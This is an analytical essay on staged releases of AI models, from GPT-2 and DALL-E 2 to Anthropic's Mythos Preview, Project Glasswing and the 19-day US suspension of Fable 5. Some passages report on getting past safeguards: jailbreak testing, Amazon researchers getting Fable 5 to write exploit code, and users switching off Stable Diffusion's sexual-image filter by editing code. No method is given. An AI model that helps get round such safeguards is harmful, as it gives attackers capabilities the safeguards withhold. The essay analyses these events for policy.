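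Outsiders published models as large as the full GPT-2 before OpenAI did. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger language model, CTRL. Someone who wanted a model of that size had to wait about six months instead of nine. Part of that wait came from other groups' restraint. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published the full-size model.

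OpenAI and its partners spent the time studying the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the last stage added little to what was already public in August. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone.

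By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could not monitor people who ran the weights privately, so it may have missed some. But if hardly anyone misused the August version, whose text was nearly as credible, holding back the largest version probably prevented little harm. The research was a clearer benefit, although OpenAI could have done much of it before announcing the model.

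### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It kept the weights private and at first let in only a few hundred people, to learn how they used the model and improve its safeguards. In May it was adding up to 1,000 users a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list, and on 28 September, 175 days after the announcement, it opened the service to anyone.

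By then the public had alternatives. The start-up Midjourney had opened its image generator to everyone in July. On 22 August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. Users could switch off its filter against sexual images by editing a few lines of code.

Stable Diffusion depended little on access to DALL-E 2. Academics had published its main technique in December 2021, and its developers trained it on pictures from the web. They did use OpenAI's CLIP, a model that links text to images, but OpenAI had already published its weights. DALL-E 2's launch may have attracted money and attention to the field, but a stricter waiting list would not have changed that.

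OpenAI used the months to change how the model depicted people when a request did not specify race or gender, and to relax a ban on editing real faces once it had better filters. These changes helped OpenAI's customers and made its product harder to abuse. They had no effect on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could use from August onwards to make pictures that OpenAI forbade.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

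When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access because it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good at exploiting them. About 50 organisations got access at first. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, and offered $4 million to open-source security groups. Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing of dangerous abilities, told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The staged release may therefore have delayed public access by less than it seems, since Anthropic might not have opened the model that spring anyway.

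On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a comparable model with filters against hacking requests. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests but probably not at building exploits.

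Anthropic also used the time to work on its filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak and failed, although Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. On 2 June Anthropic had written that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" strong enough safeguards. Only a week later, it considered its own ready. It may have been waiting for the final test results, but *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from that statement to a public launch.

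The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

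Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed. The best indirect evidence comes from Epoch AI, which counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, published each month. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview's announcement. Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product along with a fix, so many of these were probably repaired. Epoch AI cautions that some of the rise may reflect more interest in finding bugs, and OpenAI's models were also helping defenders.

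Outsiders can follow the open-source half of the work more closely. Anthropic's own staff scanned over 1,000 projects and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out the figures for 22 May, day 45 of the 63, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
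|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By 22 May maintainers had patched a somewhat higher share of the serious flaws, 75 of the 530 (14%) that Anthropic had reported as high or critical severity. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Many reports were only weeks old, well inside the usual 90-day deadline. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it. And some had so much to do that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

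By November the first reason was much weaker, since the reports from May were long past 90 days, yet 88% of all reported flaws still had no known patch. Many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so some were probably false alarms. Even so, the main obstacle was clearly a shortage of human labour, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company had over 29,000 candidates and had the staff to review only about 6,000.

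A weaker model led to more fixes where the owners of the code were ready to act. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers' own staff used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their companies' programs. This suggests that restricted access to the best model was often not what held defenders back.

### What 63 days were worth

The head-start formula gives a rough idea of how much protection a window of 63 days could bring. With Commey's starting rates of m = 2.5 a year for defenders and s = 0.95 for adversaries, and t = 63/365 years,

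2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 63/365)) ≈ 0.33.

Even with no adversaries, only 35% of defenders would finish within 63 days, because at that rate protection takes 4.8 months on average. So on these assumptions, the short window matters far more than the adversaries' speed.

Commey's rates are only illustrations, so the figure does not mean that Glasswing succeeded one time in three. The window may also have lasted longer than 63 days, because the public got Fable 5 with its hacking skills blocked. If the window ran until late August, when Z.ai had planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, it lasted 143 days and the same rates give a figure of 0.54. This assumes that GLM-5.3 was an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, which is uncertain.

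The patching record allows a crude check on m, at least for open-source software. Maintainers patched 532 reported flaws between 22 May and 2 November. If reports came in steadily, about 3,000 were waiting at any time during those 0.45 years, so the yearly rate was

532 / (3,000 × 0.45) ≈ 0.4.

With m = 0.4, the chance of a head start in 63 days falls to about 6%. The true repair rate for dangerous flaws is probably higher, since the 3,000 include minor bugs and mistaken reports that nobody will fix, and Anthropic misses some silent repairs. However, a patch protects only people who install it. Some companies fix flaws much faster than either rate. Mozilla, for example, repaired hundreds in one version and can update its users' browsers automatically. The 63 days probably helped users of such companies' software a good deal, but did little for people using software that a few volunteers maintain.

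Commey recommends ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. Anthropic's milestone for its public launch was the strength of its filters rather than any number of patches, which is defensible as long as the filters keep working.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US order that closed Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the model's launch, also covered Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

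The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A hosted service can usually tell which country a customer connects or pays from, but neither establishes citizenship. A French engineer in Texas may have an American address, bank card and employer, and an American on holiday in Paris may connect from a French network. Business accounts are even harder to check, since one account may serve thousands of employees or pass on requests from the company's own customers. Anthropic would have needed passports or similar documents from a vast number of people, so it switched both models off for everyone.

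The government had acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic claimed that other public models could do the same, and tested them on Amazon's material to support this. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If those tests were fair, attackers could already use other models to do what Amazon's researchers had done, so the suspension kept no dangerous capability out of their reach.

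On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations (over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It returned with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first of the scale's four criteria is in effect marginal risk, or how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do.

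The 19-day suspension was far too short to serve as a natural experiment in withholding a frontier model. A follower takes months to train a model, so any effect would appear much later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. With the invented rates from the simple model of competing routes (1.6 a year in total, 0.5 from distillation), closing off distillation for 19 days adds about six days to an average wait of seven and a half months, which is too small a change for any existing measure of the lag to detect.

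The real effect was probably smaller still. Followers could keep the answers they had collected in the first three days and go on using GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and other models. They also had reason to expect Fable 5 back, so they had little incentive to change their training to work without it. Anthropic shut everyone out at once, so there was no group with continued access to compare them with.

### Trusted access and its critics

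OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to people they have vetted. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was already running when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported in June that its members use the less restricted GPT-5.5 to hunt for bugs, study malware and work out how attacks were carried out. Anthropic moved towards the same system on 6 October. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the home page of Anthropic's programme, announces three tiers of access that security teams can apply for and places the existing partners in one of them.

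One complaint is that Glasswing is mostly publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that outsiders have to take Anthropic's figures on trust. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked those figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them.

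He was harsher in his November count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and called the result "a staggering failure". He also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day that the ledger showed 217. The gap is a fair reason to criticise the record-keeping, but the lower number may not be the right one. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, adds that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were never very useful to attackers,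 or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Its ledger lists a code computed from each finding, so outsiders can later check that the published details match what the company recorded. That answers part of Schneier's objection about trust. It doesn't show that the findings matter, and the severity ratings suggest that Anthropic's early totals made them sound worse than they were. Schneier's point about finding flaws is also plausible, but Mythos Preview did better in the independent tests of exploiting them.

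Critics also question who gets access. Anthropic named eleven organisations at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because a security firm with access can build products that a firm without it may be unable to match. The developers also benefit, because they can sell a dangerous ability while keeping a reputation for caution.

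The usual argument for giving large suppliers access first is that their repairs protect everyone who uses their software, so a hospital that runs Windows doesn't need its own access to the model. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The argument is strong for starting with large suppliers but weaker for letting two companies decide which of several competing security firms gets the model. Anthropic didn't open an application process until October, six months after the first partners had started.

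Small defenders remain the hardest group to reach. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 members. Anthropic has since offered more people its model's results without access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 now scans code for business customers, and that Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. In October the company launched free scans for open-source projects that sign up.

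Sharing a model's results is safer than sharing the model, but someone still has to check them. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports from the free scanner about the program curl. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. A project with one part-time maintainer could spend weeks reviewing such a list. In July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which is meant to check and prioritise flaws found with AI before passing them to defenders. That could relieve maintainers of much of the sorting, but as Commey notes, the announcement included no figures on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they receive.

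### Approval before release

The developer chose the stages in all these cases, except for the suspension and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The bill is one of three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

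A law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would weaken one common reason for releasing early. A developer gains little by waiting alone if it expects its American rivals to release anyway, but under such a law they would all need permission. Anthropic itself asked in June for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so its effect on the spread of a capability would still depend on how soon such a company could catch up and how much it had learned from models the regulator had already approved.

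The regulator would also need a sensible way to judge how much risk a release adds. In June the government shut down a model over a behaviour that, by Anthropic's account, a small older model could reproduce. A regulator might block releases that add no risk if it ignored what available models can already do. But if it compared each model only with the latest competitor, it could approve a long series of small increases in risk. And if approval covered only release, developers could keep using an unapproved model for their own research, so a long review might widen their lead over everyone else, including defenders waiting for the model.
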